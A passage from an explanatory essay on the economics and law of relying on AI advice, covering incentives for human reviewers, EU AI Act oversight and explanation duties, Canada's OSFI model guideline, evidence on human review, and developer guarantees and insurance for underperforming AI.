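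*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that under any payment rule based only on accuracy, the pay needed to keep people checking grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero. The paper's remedy is to plant errors in some of the outputs and pay a bonus for catching them. If 5% of outputs contained a planted error, a bonus of about $44 per catch would make checking worthwhile. The firm would pay it on about 4.5% of outputs, an average of about $2 per output, however good the AI was. The remedy works only if workers can't tell planted errors from natural ones.

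These models assume that workers weigh only money against effort, which is too cynical about many doctors and engineers. But firms may redesign jobs so that careful work matters less. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026) argue in *Toward a Bad Job Economy* that AI makes acceptable work much easier but excellent work only a little easier, so firms have to pay more for the extra effort. Some firms will settle for acceptable work at lower wages, even where careful work would create more value than it costs.

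### Legal duties to review and explain

Lawmakers have addressed some of these concerns by requiring human review or reasons. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop them. This requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, a type of system on the market before the relevant date generally stays exempt until its design changes significantly.

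Article 86, as reproduced in RGPD's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, lets people affected by a decision ask the organisation that used a high-risk system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and that the person believes have harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. It doesn't require the organisation to explain everything that happens inside the model.

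The postponement covers only three sections of the Act's Chapter III, as ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* sets out. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But one of the postponed sections contains the provision that classifies these systems as high-risk, so it is uncertain whether anybody can use the right before December 2027. Until then, people can still rely on the EU's data protection law, which since 2018 has given them a right to human intervention in many fully automated decisions.

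These rules will seldom apply to a chemist choosing which compound to make, because the Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research. Canada's rules for financial institutions are closer to the research director's problem, since they cover models that guide a firm's own spending. Those rules, set out in *Guideline E-23* from the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), take effect on 1 May 2027 for federally regulated banks, insurers, and trust and loan companies.

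How much explanation the guideline requires depends on the model's purpose, its autonomy and its possible effect on customers. Firms should consider "alternative controls" for black boxes, and OSFI's *Backgrounder* confirms that the guideline bans no type of model. Reviewers independent of the developers must assess each model, with more scrutiny for riskier ones. Firms must also monitor results and record the version in use and its limits. The guideline lists excessive overrides by staff as a possible reason to retire a model. These requirements depend mostly on testing and track records, so a bank could justify using a model that nobody can fully explain.

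### Whether these duties improve decisions

The AI Act's oversight duty has not begun to apply, so its effects are unknown, but experiments give little reason to expect human reviewers to make decisions more accurate. On average, people and AI working together have done worse than the better of the two alone, and managers who overruled a hiring test mostly chose worse workers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites an experiment by Green and Chen in which participants decided pretrial cases with or without an algorithm's risk score. It reports that the score did not make their decisions more accurate and, in some conditions, widened racial disparities. However, the experiment tested the effect of giving people an algorithm's score, so it is only indirect evidence about laws that require a person to oversee an algorithm's decisions.

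In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) looked for the best way to divide cases between people and an AI. Their participants made less effort when the AI was confident. Under the best policy, the AI decided the cases it was confident about, and people decided the uncertain ones with the AI's prediction in front of them. Showing people that prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing the cases this way. A firm that had someone review every case would therefore spend much of its effort on the cases where review helped least.

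A duty to give reasons may still change decisions in ways that accuracy doesn't measure. Chan's participants avoided explanations because they were free to. A lender who had to read them could no longer claim ignorance of a bias, and might make fairer decisions but earn less as a result.

Whether or not a reason helps the reviewer, the person affected needs one to be able to contest the decision. The European consumer organisation BEUC makes this argument in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026). A rejected borrower who learns that an employment gap counted against them can produce a certificate explaining the gap, which the AI and the loan officer may not have had. Some errors will surface only this way. Even when the decision was correct, people may reasonably think that whoever refuses them a job or a loan owes them an answer and should be responsible for it.

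### Guarantees and insurance

A developer can also take over part of the loss. Suppose, as before, that an AI is either good, with 40% of its picks succeeding, or worthless, with 5% succeeding. Its developer charges 7 per pick and promises to repay the director's 10 whenever a project fails. The developer of the good AI earns 1 per pick on average, while the developer of the worthless one loses 2.5. A developer who knew that its AI was worthless would not make this offer, so the offer is evidence of quality before any results come in. The offer also lets the director keep testing a good AI after an early failure.

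The evidence is weaker if the developer is overconfident or could go bankrupt before the refunds fall due. Drug companies often limit both problems by paying a discovery partner a modest sum up front and much more if a drug reaches later trials or the market.

Insurers can cover losses when an AI system performs worse than its developer promised. Since 2018, the German reinsurer Munich Re has offered cover that pays if a system falls short of an agreed standard. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla introduced a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses caused by underperforming AI. But the *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that several large American insurers had asked regulators to let them exclude AI-related losses from their policies.

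An insurer that agrees to cover a system has money at stake and expects the system to meet the agreed standard, but that standard may be low. An insurer could safely guarantee that 15% of an AI's picks will succeed, and the research director would still lose money by funding them all without a pilot. An insurer may also refuse to cover a reliable system, because one fault in a model used by thousands of customers could produce thousands of claims at once.

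Insurance can also weaken the incentive to check the advice. A director who recovers the whole 10 after every failure has little reason to spend 0.5 on a pilot, so insurers usually leave customers with part of the loss. Insurers need past cases to set prices, so a finding without precedent will probably be among the hardest to insure.
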